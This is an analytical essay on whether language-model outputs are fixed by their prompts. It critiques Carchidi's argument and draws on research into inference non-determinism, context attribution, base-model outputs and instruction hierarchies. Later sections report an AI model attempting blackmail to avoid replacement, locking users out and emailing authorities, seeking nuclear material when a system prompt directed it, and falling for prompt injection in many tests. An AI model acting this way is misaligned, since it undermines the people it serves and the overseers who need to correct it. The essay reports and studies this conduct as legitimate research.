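Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight sets of test questions at a temperature of 0. A model's accuracy on the same questions sometimes differed by up to 15% between runs. GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of some logic puzzles, but used exactly the same words on only 37%. On college mathematics, it gave the same final answer every time on only half of the questions and never used the same wording in all ten runs. These models are now old, but *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) still lists this variation among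 the problems engineers have to work around.

Thinking Machines Lab's September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* investigates why the same prompt can produce different outputs even at a temperature of 0. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that temperature and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's birth date as May 11, 1918. The responses first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

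The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. For example, if it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab found that a chip repeating the same multiplication gives the same result every time. In ordinary use, then, the differences don't arise because the chip's parallel parts might finish in an unpredictable order, as many people had thought.

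The number of other people using the service changes from one request to the next. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When the company rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix slowed the system down, and in one test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of 34% for a later version.

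A tiny change in the scores matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. On one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on. Yuan and colleagues ran the same models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One small reasoning model's score on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. When the computer kept more digits, nearly all of this variation disappeared.

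On many commercial services, a model's output is not strictly a function of its input if "input" means the context, because the same context can lead to "Queens" when the server is quiet and to "New York City" when it is busy. The claim holds if "input" means everything the server is processing at the time, but then a reply depends partly on how many other people are using the service, though not on the text of their requests. The number of users isn't part of the context or the weights, so it belongs with the noise in the formula. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that rounding also shifts the probabilities themselves, so it may affect replies when sampling is switched on.

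### Which part of a long context mattered

The length of a passage is a poor guide to its effect on the output. In the Claude Code session described earlier, the user's request was a tiny part of the context, but without it the agent would have had no reason to look for a login fault.

An obvious way to test how much each passage matters is to delete one at a time and compute how much less likely the original reply becomes. This doesn't require generating a new reply, so the dispute about how to model the noise does not arise. But with hundreds of passages, it takes hundreds of runs. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a method that needs fewer runs. It deletes random selections of sentences, records how probable the original reply is after each deletion, and uses a simple formula to give every sentence a score. The effect of a deletion is roughly the sum of the missing sentences' scores. In one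 example, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences, because a reply usually depends on only a handful of them.

Later methods reduce the computation further. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up the method of deleting one passage at a time, for example by running the trials on a smaller model, though the results then match the original model less closely. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the model's attention mechanism instead. Researchers learn once, for a given model, how attention relates to the effects of deletion, and can then estimate those effects for a new reply with little computation.

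All of these scores can mislead when two passages have the same effect. Suppose the magazine's system prompt and the user's message each contain a request for a short reply, and either request is enough to produce one. Deleting just one of them changes nothing, so the one-at-a-time test gives both a score of zero. If a researcher instead deletes each request at random half of the time, the reply is always short when the first request is present, but only half of the time when it is absent, because the second request is then present only half of the time. Each request then gets credit for about half of the effect. Both results are correct, but someone who saw only the zeros might conclude that the requests had no effect on the reply's length.

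### How far a short prompt can steer the next token

Researchers use attribution to find the text that influenced a given reply, but when they study controllability, they choose an output first and test whether some prompt would produce it. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) gives an early and demanding definition, under which a model is controllable if every meaningful sentence has some starting text from which the model will almost certainly reach it.

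In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding a few tokens to a model's input could control its next token. They used three models of the time, the largest with 40 billion weights. For each passage from Wikipedia, they chose a target token and searched for up to ten tokens to put in front of the passage that would make the target the most probable continuation. They succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that actually came next in Wikipedia, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model already ranked as most likely. In some cases, four tokens or fewer were enough to make one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A better search might have succeeded more often, so these success rates are minimums.

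This looks like the control over speech that Skinner claimed but could not demonstrate. The experimenters named the word in advance, and the attempt could have failed. But they had no general rule for predicting which prompt would work. They found each prompt by a computer search that tried one wording after another, and such searches can produce strings that no person would write. The result also covers only a single token, with sampling switched off. Steering a whole paragraph is harder, and ordinary prompts have weaker effects, as the plastic bottles example shows.

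Getting a speaker to say a chosen word doesn't show that the speaker lacks freedom, either. Most people will say "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but Chomsky claims that they could have said something else in exactly the same situation. At a temperature of 0, and with rounding controlled, a model will always give the same output for the same input.

### Mistakes in assigning causes

If the same prompt produces two different boat names, this shows only that the prompt did not fix the output by itself, not that the names had no cause. The 80 texts about Feynman also differed although the prompt was the same, and Thinking Machines Lab found the cause and removed it. When sampling is on, the random number is one of the causes, and an engineer who recorded the seed could often produce the same name again.

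The presence of a prompt doesn't show that it caused a particular feature of the reply. The sailing magazine tells its assistant to keep a cheerful tone, and the assistant is cheerful. But its training may have made it cheerful with everyone, in which case the tone comes from the weights and deleting the instruction would change nothing. The same applies when a model blackmails someone in a test. The tester's text was in the context, and without any text there would have been no output, but this shows only that the model needed some input. To learn whether a particular instruction led to the blackmail, the tester has to remove it and run the test again.

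Comparing one run with the instruction to one without it will rarely show whether the instruction changed the output. In the example with three tokens, single runs of prompts A and B give different tokens 67% of the time, but two runs of prompt A also differ 49% of the time. One such difference is therefore very weak evidence that the prompt caused it, and many runs of each version are needed to tell the two rates apart.

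## The argument that a base model is bound to its prompt

Carchidi's case starts with the language model on its own, before anyone adds tools or a timer. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* calls this a base model, but uses the term more broadly than usual, so that it also covers the chat-trained model inside a chatbot. Carchidi made much the same case in 2024 and again in a magazine essay in 2025. Put together, the argument has four premises:

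1. A model writes only when it receives input.
2. A model always writes when it receives input.
3. What a model writes is a function of that input.
4. We can name the stimulus that controls the writing in advance, without seeing the reply.

Carchidi concludes that stimuli control everything a model writes, and that the model therefore lacks stimulus-freedom however good the text is. The fourth premise is meant to avoid Chomsky's objection to Skinner, who could identify the stimulus for a remark only after hearing the remark. According to the preprint, this problem doesn't arise with language models, because we know where the stimulus is before the model writes anything.

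Each premise is true on some reading, but those readings often claim less than the conclusion needs.

### A model has to be started

The first premise is correct as a description of the software. A language model is a file of numbers until a program runs it on some context, and it does not start conversations by itself. The preprint contrasts this with the view of Wilhelm von Humboldt, an early nineteenth-century linguist, that human mental power could make a "sudden and unforeseen intrusion" into a course of events otherwise governed by cause and effect.

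The input can be almost nothing, though. Many models receive a marker for the start of a text before any words, and they will still write a text if a developer gives them only that marker. Because the marker is always the same, it can't explain why one text is about income tax and the next about goats. Similarly, opening the lid of a music box makes it play, but the pins on its cylinder determine the tune.

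The premise therefore shows that input causes the writing in the trigger sense, which nobody disputes even for people, but it doesn't show that the input determines the words. Carchidi could fairly answer that something that can never speak first is already unlike a person, who may break a silence because a thought occurred to them. But people are never without input. Someone who speaks up in a quiet room has been seeing, hearing and digesting all along, and we can't remove all that input to test whether they would still have spoken.

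In the 2024 article *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Carchidi allows that a free machine is possible in principle, even one made of silicon. It would act without prompts, and its output would stay sensible without programmers continually correcting it. Carchidi adds that it is nearly self-defeating to look for this freedom in a machine that people have set up and directed to produce the output.

### Silence, refusals and ended chats

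The second premise has a simple counterexample. Developers usually mark the end of each text in a model's training data with a special token. The model learns to predict that token like any other, so it gives the token some probability at every step, and the software stops generating text when it picks that token. If this happens at the first step, the user receives a blank reply. If the token's probability at the first step is 0.2%, about one run in 500 will produce nothing.

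Carchidi could say that the end marker is itself an output, since the model has done its computation and the software has picked a token. This saves the premise by counting silence as a response, but by that definition people always respond too, because ignoring a question is also doing something. The preprint notes that people often say nothing even when there is plenty to prompt them to speak, and presents this as a sign of their freedom. If silence is evidence of freedom in people, it is hard to see why it should not be any evidence of freedom in a model.

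A better answer is that the blank reply has the same causes as any other. The context and the weights determined the probability of the end marker, just as they determined the probability of the word "Kittiwake", so sometimes writing nothing does not make a model free. This seems right, but it means that the argument doesn't need its second premise. Whether a model always writes matters much less than what determines its output, including when it stops.

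A refusal is a piece of text, so it fits the second premise, but it shows that a model can fail to do what the prompt asks. Carchidi's 2024 article treats refusals as part of the training, in which people reward the model for turning down requests they consider illegal or unethical. On that account, a refusal is as much a product of outside control as a helpful answer. A stimulus can control behavior without being obeyed, as when a cat runs away from a whistle meant to call it.

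Since August 2025, some models have also been able to end a conversation. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced the change for Anthropic's consumer chat apps. The model may end a chat when the user explicitly asks, or as a last resort after several failed attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation. Anthropic directs it not to do so if someone may be at imminent risk of harm. Once a chat ends, the user can't send more messages in it, but can start a new one or edit an earlier message. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly in case its models have welfare that matters morally, which it considers highly uncertain.

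The feature is still in use. In October 2026, Anthropic banned sustained and needless abuse of Claude, with ending conversations as the main means of enforcement, according to Geo.tv's *Anthropic's new policy allows Claude to end abusive conversations* (2026).

The model's ability to end a chat is consistent with Carchidi's claim, made a year before the feature appeared, that a model will not decide against generating an output "absent internal or external instructions to the contrary". Anthropic gave the model both the means to end a chat and instructions about when to use them. The model must also produce some output that the app can recognise as a signal to close the chat, so strictly speaking it still answers the last message.

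The condition makes the premise hard to test. The preprint similarly claims that a model always produces an output "unless programmed otherwise", and that such programming only reinforces the point. If every reply confirms the rule and every silence is attributed to programming, no behaviour could count against it. Carchidi might reply that the issue is where the behaviour comes from, and that in this case we know. But we know only part of it. In tests before release, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it had the option. Having the option doesn't explain why the model took it, and the rest of the explanation presumably lies in training.

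The user's messages alone don't determine what the model does either. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's attempt to provoke the model into ending the conversation, but the model kept chatting.

### The contribution of the weights

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. According to the preprint, a model "deterministically generates an output value" when it receives a prompt, and the output is a function of the input. But in the formula *y* = *f*(context, weights, noise), the output also depends on the weights and the noise.

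The premise is false if it means that the input alone determines the output, because another model given the same prompt will usually write something else. It is true on the weaker reading that the output depends on both the input and what is inside the system, but that is probably true of people as well. What the friend said in front of the painting depended on the painting and the state of the friend's brain, and anyone who thinks that brains are physical systems will call the remark a function of both, perhaps with some chance added. Carchidi rejects that description of people, but the premise about models doesn't refute it.

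The 2024 article's wording seems to avoid the problem. It says that a combination of "internal and external stimuli" controls a model, and its example of an internal stimulus is a programmed rule that sometimes picks the second- or third-likeliest token. One could extend the phrase to the weights, so that the premise covers everything that affects the output. But Chomsky accused Skinner of doing this when Skinner moved the stimulus inside the organism. Carchidi's 2025 essay, *Rescuing Mind from the Machines*, objects to the same move when it is applied to people, on the grounds that calling a brain state a "stimulus" empties the word of its psychological meaning. It is hard to see why the word should keep that meaning when we apply it to a model's weights.

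Carchidi's better defence is that the weights don't change from one request to the next. If a model writes about boats at noon and about tax at one o'clock, the difference must come from the prompts or from chance. For someone using a single model, this is the explanation that matters. But if two models receive the same words, and one writes about number theory while the other writes a fantasy story, the prompt can't explain the difference.

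### What models write when given almost nothing

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, made this comparison on a large scale. They wrote 36 very short openings, in six styles, that did not mention a topic. Some were conversational, such as "Actually,", and others sounded like the start of an explanation ("Let's break this down.") or an article ("This article presents,"). Six were only punctuation. They gave these openings to 16 models from four families and let each model continue until the software picked an end marker or the text reached 4,096 tokens. They collected 16,000 texts from each model, or 256,000 in all.

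They also left out the chat template. A model given "Let's think step by step." with the template tends to ask what the user would like to think through, while without it the model just keeps writing.

GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, then labelled each text by subject. Because some of the texts were its own, Kwon and Zou had two outside models relabel about an eighth of them all, and the overall pattern held. The texts covered a wide range of subjects, including archaeology, cooking, law and fashion, but the most common subjects differed between model families.

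| Model family | Content that stood out | Share on programming or mathematics | Share on religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | Algorithms and number theory | 51.7% | Under 0.05% |
| DeepSeek | Religious texts | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Multiple-choice exam questions | 22.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama (Meta) | Literature, psychology and philosophy | Lowest of the four | 1.9% |

The families also differed in how advanced their material was. Another model rated 68% of GPT-OSS's programming texts as advanced or expert, compared with 28% of Llama's. DeepSeek's programming texts tended to use Fortran, an old scientific language. Given a single text, a simple classifier identified the model family correctly 80% of the time. Always guessing Qwen, which supplied seven of the 16 models, would have been right about 44% of the time. The classifier identified the exact model half the time,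 compared with about one time in 16 for random guessing.

About 7% of the texts broke down into repetition. Kwon and Zou counted a breakdown when a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and made up at least 5% of the text. Once the repetition began, it nearly always continued to the length limit. It happened in 10.3% of Qwen's texts and 1.9% of DeepSeek's, though DeepSeek's breakdowns tended to start earlier.

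The models also repeated different things. GPT-OSS mostly repeated scraps of formatting, such as empty code blocks. Qwen's loops were longer, averaging 250 characters, and about 9% of them contained Chinese. Many of the loops from Qwen and GPT-OSS were polite customer-service phrases, like "let me know" and "feel free to", and Qwen often added emojis to them. Some of Llama's loops repeated links to social media accounts. Most of the links found in such loops were dead or invented, but one Llama text gave Facebook and Instagram addresses that led to a real person's accounts in January 2026.

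The word "Actually," does not explain why a model would go on to write about Fortran or the Gospel of Matthew. Every model received openings from the same set, so the differences between model families must come mainly from the weights, and therefore from training. This comparison is a counterfactual test of whether the weights affect the output, and it clearly shows that they do. When a prompt contains almost no information, the weights determine nearly all of the content.

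The openings still had some influence on the topic, even those that were only punctuation. Openings that sounded like the start of an article led more often to medicine and biology, while conversational and punctuation-only ones led more often to mathematics and programming. Kwon and Zou also split the openings within each style into two halves and found that the results hardly differed, so the exact words mattered less than the kind of document they suggested.

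None of the 16 models was a base model in the strict sense, because companies had already trained all of them to follow instructions, to reason at length, or both. That training is presumably where the polite phrases came from. The experiment therefore can't separate what a model learned in its initial training from what it learned later. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's exam questions reflect a large amount of exam material in its training, but they have no direct evidence. They also found that how often a model writes about a subject is a poor guide to its ability in that subject. GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law, but it isn't necessarily worse than the others on legal tests.

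There is much less evidence about true base models. An independent experimenter ran a small base version of Llama 3 about 20 times under each of several conditions, feeding its output back in as the next input. With empty and one-word prompts, the model produced no structured text and tended to repeat a single word. When the input opened with a sentence telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, it began to use the language of roles and instructions. These results are weak evidence because stray text from the program's interface had leaked into the empty-prompt runs, the scoring relied on simple word patterns, and feeding a model its own output probably encourages repetition. They are still a reason not to assume that every model can draw on a wide range of topics when the prompt is empty.

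Carchidi could accept all of these results and say that training data are input too, since the Fortran also came from outside the model, only earlier. That is true, but it changes the claim from one about the prompt to one about everything that has ever affected the model. People's words also depend heavily on what they have heard. Someone brought up in Lyon will probably swear in French on stubbing a toe, but we don't normally say that a childhood in Lyon controls everything they say. If the argument relies on a speaker's whole history, Carchidi needs a further reason to treat models and people differently.

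### Whether chance loosens the tie

Another objection to the third premise is that a sampled reply may be stimulus-free, if the random number used in sampling makes the response depend less on the stimulus.

Carchidi answered in 2024 that a model can be random without being free of stimuli, because its operations are still determined. The science writer Philip Ball finds agency even in flies and cockroaches, since they can respond in different ways to the same stimulus and select among those responses to reach a goal. Carchidi replies in the 2025 essay that a cockroach fleeing a puff of air along a random path is still influenced by the puff, and that a fruit fly does not show free will by varying its turns at random. Carchidi therefore doubts the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell's tentative suggestion that a little low-level randomness might help a machine towards freedom.

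The cockroach is a good analogy for sampling. Suppose the sailing magazine's assistant would suggest any of ten seabirds, each with a probability of 10%. The user can't predict which one it will suggest, but it will always be a seabird that names a boat, because the context and the weights have ruled out everything else. A random number then determines which of the ten it is. That number has no connection with the boat, the user or the purpose of the request, so it would be odd to call its contribution freedom.

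This doesn't rescue the third premise as the preprint states it. With sampling on, the prompt does not determine the model's output, and the preprint says elsewhere that the content can be indeterminate. But the reply does show that a prompt can fail to determine a text without the text being free. Stimulus-freedom therefore can't be defined as just the absence of a fixed link between stimulus and response, because a roulette wheel would meet that definition.

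According to the preprint, an advocate of random machines would have to show that their behaviour is intentional and appropriate as well as detached from identifiable stimuli. People would also have to find it appropriate without treating the machine as an extension of themselves. Being intentional isn't one of the three features that Chomsky drew from Descartes, all of which are supposed to be visible in what a speaker says. A sampled reply is unpredictable and often fits the occasion, which comes close to Collins's description of a speaker who has "harnessed randomness". If that isn't enough, what's missing is someone who means the words, and we can't find out whether a machine contains such a someone by checking how its outputs depend on its inputs.

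### Naming the stimulus beforehand

The fourth premise is the most interesting because it is supposed to give the argument about models what Skinner's argument about people lacked. *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* says we can tell that a prompt will produce a reply without knowing details such as the mood of the person typing or even what the prompt is about.

But without reading the prompt, we can predict only that the model will reply. Skinner's difficulty was explaining the content of a response, such as why the visitor said "Dutch" instead of asking about a camping trip. To match what Skinner attempted, Carchidi would have to name in advance what in the context makes the assistant say "Kittiwake".

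The whole context can't explain the reply, for the same reason that the whole painting couldn't. With sampling on, the assistant could have said "Gannet" in exactly the same context. We could predict from the context that the reply would contain a name, and probably that it would be short, since the magazine's limit is two sentences. We can make similar predictions about people, since a friend who is asked how a concert was will very likely talk about the concert.

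With a long context, the resemblance to Skinner's problem is even closer. Suppose the magazine gives its assistant forty old articles, and the assistant then advises the user to avoid names that are hard to make out over a radio. One article may have prompted this advice, or several together, or none, if the model learned it in training. Before the reply, nobody had reason to single out a passage about radios. Attribution methods such as ContextCite find influential passages, but they work backwards from a finished reply. So we identify the stimulus when we see the response, which is what Chomsky complained of in almost the same words.

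One of Carchidi's two good answers is that we can test the guess. An engineer who suspects a particular article can delete it and run the model again many times, and if the advice about radios turns up just as often, the guess was wrong. Skinner's theorist had no such test. A cause we discover afterwards may still be real, as long as the claim about it could have failed a test.

The other answer is stronger, although the preprint doesn't use it. An engineer who has the context, the weights and the random seed, and who keeps the arithmetic consistent, can run a copy of the model before the user sees the reply. The engineer can then predict every word of it exactly, which Skinner never came close to doing with speech.

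To predict the model's output, however, an engineer has to copy the entire system, including billions of weights, so the prediction isn't made from the stimulus alone. The copy also doesn't reveal which part of the prompt mattered. Chomsky criticized Skinner for leaving out a creature's internal structure, and leaving out a language model's weights would likewise ruin the prediction.

The premise can therefore establish that all the causes of a model's reply are available before the reply exists, so the text is not uncaused. Whether this separates models from people depends on whether the same is true of human remarks, which nobody can test by copying a person.

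### Functional appropriateness

Language models have become much better at saying suitable things, but Carchidi argues that they show functional appropriateness, meaning that their output is suitable only in the sense that it serves an end set by people. McGilvray ruled out this sense of appropriateness for human speech.

*Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled* illustrates this with OpenAI's early models. In 2019 the company described GPT-2 as far from usable. Four years later GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. In between, people had kept adjusting the models to give answers they found useful. According to the preprint, each model either functions or malfunctions by its users' standards, and getting better means functioning more reliably. The 2024 article similarly argues that if companies have to give a model chat training to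 get suitable answers, the model couldn't use language appropriately before that training.

The argument applies even to discoveries. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Carchidi grants that this seems creative, but argues that the disproof is related to its prompt in the same way a wrong answer would have been, even if the model somehow understood that the disproof was correct. Carchidi thinks the model lacks freedom, which neither cleverness nor understanding would give it.

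This is a fair objection to measuring freedom by exam results. A perfect score on a bar exam doesn't show whether the candidate could have walked out. But functional appropriateness is not an independent argument against models. Carchidi says that a model's replies are merely functional partly because stimuli cause them, which is what the four premises were meant to prove. Someone who thinks the premises don't prove this has no reason yet to accept that the replies are appropriate only in a lesser sense.

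The fact that training reshaped a model doesn't settle the question either. Children also learn what to say from people who correct them, and for years many of their remarks don't suit the situation. We don't conclude that an adult's tactful remark at a funeral serves only the purposes of the parents who taught them tact. Carchidi would probably answer that adults can use the skill for their own purposes, including to mock somebody, whereas a model's purposes are always someone else's. That may be right, but a model's training history is compatible with its purposes being its own or someone else's.

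The distinction between functioning and malfunctioning is hard to apply to the near-empty prompts. Nobody asked Llama for a story or set any end that a story would serve, yet one of its texts has characters, dialogue and a plot about a woman who sees children in her dreams. Judging the texts by the researchers' aim, which was to see what would come out, doesn't settle the question, because the endless empty code blocks served that aim equally well.

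### Tests for scheming

Carchidi also uses the argument against experiments in which models appear to scheme or blackmail someone, for example when a company is about to replace them. In Carchidi's view, the results aren't evidence that the model is inclined to act this way, because a machine, in Descartes's vocabulary, can't have inclinations.

The preprint's first reply is that such research is possible only because the model cannot choose otherwise. Its output has a fixed relation to its surroundings, so whatever it does in the test is a function of the test. This can't be right as it stands, because psychologists run experiments on people, and Carchidi thinks that people can choose otherwise. An experiment needs only some regularity in its subjects' behavior, which free subjects might also show. The claim that the model's behavior is a function of the test also leaves out the weights,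 as the third premise does. If two models go through an identical scenario and one resorts to blackmail far more often, the scenario doesn't explain the difference.

The second reply is about the word "misaligned", which researchers apply to a model that acts against the aims of the people using it. Carchidi would call such a model a malfunctioning system, because "misaligned" suggests intentions that nobody has shown it to have. This objection has some merit, since a report that a model "wanted" to avoid replacement goes beyond the evidence of a transcript. But "malfunction" requires an agreed function. If a model is instructed to protect a project whatever the consequences, and it then threatens an executive who plans to cancel the project, it has followed one person's instructions and violated everyone else's expectations, so whether it malfunctioned depends on whose aims we use to judge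 it.

Most of this dispute depends on which of two meanings "inclined" has. In the Cartesian sense, a speaker inclined to say something remains free not to say it, whereas in the ordinary sense a door can be inclined to stick in wet weather. The ordinary sense is enough for safety researchers, because a company about to release a model needs to know how often, and under what conditions, the model will do harm. Kwon and Zou's results show that weights can carry strong tendencies that appear across many openings. A single blackmail scenario can't show such a broad tendency, however often researchers repeat it. They would have to vary the company, the threat and the wording, and see whether the blackmail persisted.

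## What a system prompt changes

When a prompt is nearly empty, the model's weights determine what the text is about. But companies usually put a system prompt of thousands of words before whatever the user types. To a user who can't see it, a reply may seem to have nothing to do with the conversation.

### One stream of tokens

A system prompt consists of tokens in the same context as the user's message, and only its position and markers distinguish the two. If the model follows a sailing magazine's system prompt over the user's instructions, that is a result of training.

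OpenAI proposed this kind of training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which compares a language model to an operating system. An operating system runs trusted code in "kernel mode", with full access to the computer, and restricts other programs. Language models treated every instruction as trusted, so text on a stranger's web page could direct a model much as its developer's instructions could. The proposed training teaches a model to follow the more privileged instruction whenever two conflict.

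The first version had three levels. The researchers generated conversations in which instructions from different levels conflicted, and used them to train GPT-3.5, first on example replies and then with human feedback. For the sailing magazine, the system message might limit answers to two sentences while the user demands five hundred words, and the example reply would be two sentences long. After enough such examples, a model tends to follow the higher-level instruction in new conflicts too.

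Unlike an operating system, which blocks a forbidden action however a program requests it, a model has only a learned tendency to obey higher-ranked instructions, held in the same weights as all its other tendencies. A higher rank therefore makes obedience more likely but can't guarantee it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five levels and treats violations of the top levels as more serious. It reports that no earlier published method had trained more than three or four levels, or tested every level against every other. Going from three levels to five raises the number of pairs to test from three to ten.

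### OpenAI's ranking in October 2026

OpenAI now sets out its ranking of instructions in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide, lists the levels from highest to lowest as root, system, developer and user. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models also need to understand people's intentions so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

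In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". The Model Spec is still the only source of root-level instructions. A user can override a user-level principle by saying so, and hints in the context can override the weakest rules, called guidelines.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models to respect the boundaries it sets. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The model can therefore learn OpenAI's rules, which rank highest, during training, while it receives the developer's and user's instructions as text. As a result, a reply may follow a rule that does not appear in the context.

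The new version also gives more guidance on using the context. In one example, a user asks the assistant to order chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby. The context includes an old order confirmation in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. The assistant should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. The user's request doesn't mention peanuts, so anyone who saw only the request and the reply might think nothing had prompted the question.

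### How reliably models follow the ranking

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but only tests can show how often they do. In 2025 Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4, which Willison quotes. One test used about 600 prompt injection scenarios, in which text the model comes across while working, such as a pop-up on a web page, is meant to divert it from the user's instructions. Claude Opus 4 resisted 71% of the attacks on its own and 89% with additional safeguards. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted 74% and 88%, so the newer model was slightly worse without the safeguards.

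A model can also obey its system prompt too readily. An early, unreleased version of Claude Opus 4 tried to help find weapons-grade nuclear material on a simulated dark web when a system prompt directed it to. In tests where the released model had access to a command line and its users were committing serious wrongdoing, adding just a phrase like "take initiative" to the system prompt often led it to act very boldly, sometimes by locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and the police.

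Anthropic's best-known blackmail test also used a system prompt, which told Claude Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model read emails implying that a company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, and more often when they implied that it didn't. This comparison shows that the content of the emails affected how often the model attempted blackmail, but it doesn't show how much the instruction in the system prompt contributed.

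### The same fact in two positions

A model might respond differently to the same information depending on whether it comes from the system prompt or the user. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested this on six commercial models in *Position is Power*. They told each model, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, that its user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Hindus or union leaders. They then asked for 200 words about each of the 50 groups and used a separate program to score how negative each description was.

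For each group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest negativity score it received for any audience from the highest. If a model's description of centrists scores 0.7 when the user is a socialist, 0.1 when the user is a liberal, and somewhere in between for every other audience, the spread is 0.6. The researchers averaged the spreads over all 50 groups and called the result bias, but it also measures how much a description depends on one fact in the context.

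| Model | Average spread with the fact in the system prompt, minus the spread with it in the user's message |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.003 |
| GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |

The difference was larger in each company's bigger model. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When the socialist and the nationalist identified themselves, both got a bland account of people in the middle of the political spectrum.

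The researchers also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as choosing who should receive an organ transplant. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which here is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Four patients make six pairs, and only B and C swapped places, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. In five of the six models, identifying the user in the system prompt changed the rankings more than identifying them in the user's message did, compared with rankings made without any information about the user.

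These results don't isolate the effect of position, because the words differed too. The user's version was only "I am" followed by the group. The system version stated whom the model was talking to and added an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A socialist slant is a reasonable way to follow that instruction, which the user's version lacked. The study does show that text a user can't see may affect the answer, but the extra spread could come from the added instruction. A cleaner test would put the same sentences in both positions.

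### Grok's replies about South Africa

On 14 May 2025, people who asked Grok about ordinary subjects began to get answers about South African politics. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies to posts on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when someone asked it to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, Grok explained "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans, and an anti-apartheid song. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives another case, in which a podcast had asked about a baseball player's statistics. These replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

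xAI explained the next day that someone had modified the prompt of Grok's reply bot without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. In the company's words, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which violated its internal policies and core values. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change. The company admitted that whoever made it had got round the usual review of prompt changes, and promised new checks on its employees. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

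The company also promised to monitor Grok constantly and to publish its system prompt. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, this was the second such incident that year. In February, an xAI engineer had instructed Grok to censor posts accusing Musk of spreading misinformation, and users noticed the problem first in that case too.

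Grok's remarks in reply to the question about Scherzer's salary were caused by text in its context that the user couldn't see. To the user, they looked unrelated to anything in the conversation. Cordemoy wanted signs that bore no relation to the state a body was in, and someone who saw only the public posts might have mistakenly thought that the remarks met that condition. They also failed the other half of the Cartesian standard, since nobody found them a fitting response to a question about baseball.

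xAI's explanation fits the timing, as the behaviour appeared after the change and ended within hours. It doesn't explain why an instruction about one political topic affected answers about baseball. The instruction may have applied to every reply, or the model may have applied it too widely, and the statement doesn't give the wording that would help to decide between these.

Judging whether an output was independent of its input requires the whole context, including the system prompt, saved memories and tool results. Without it, an output that seems unprompted may have been prompted by something the user couldn't see.

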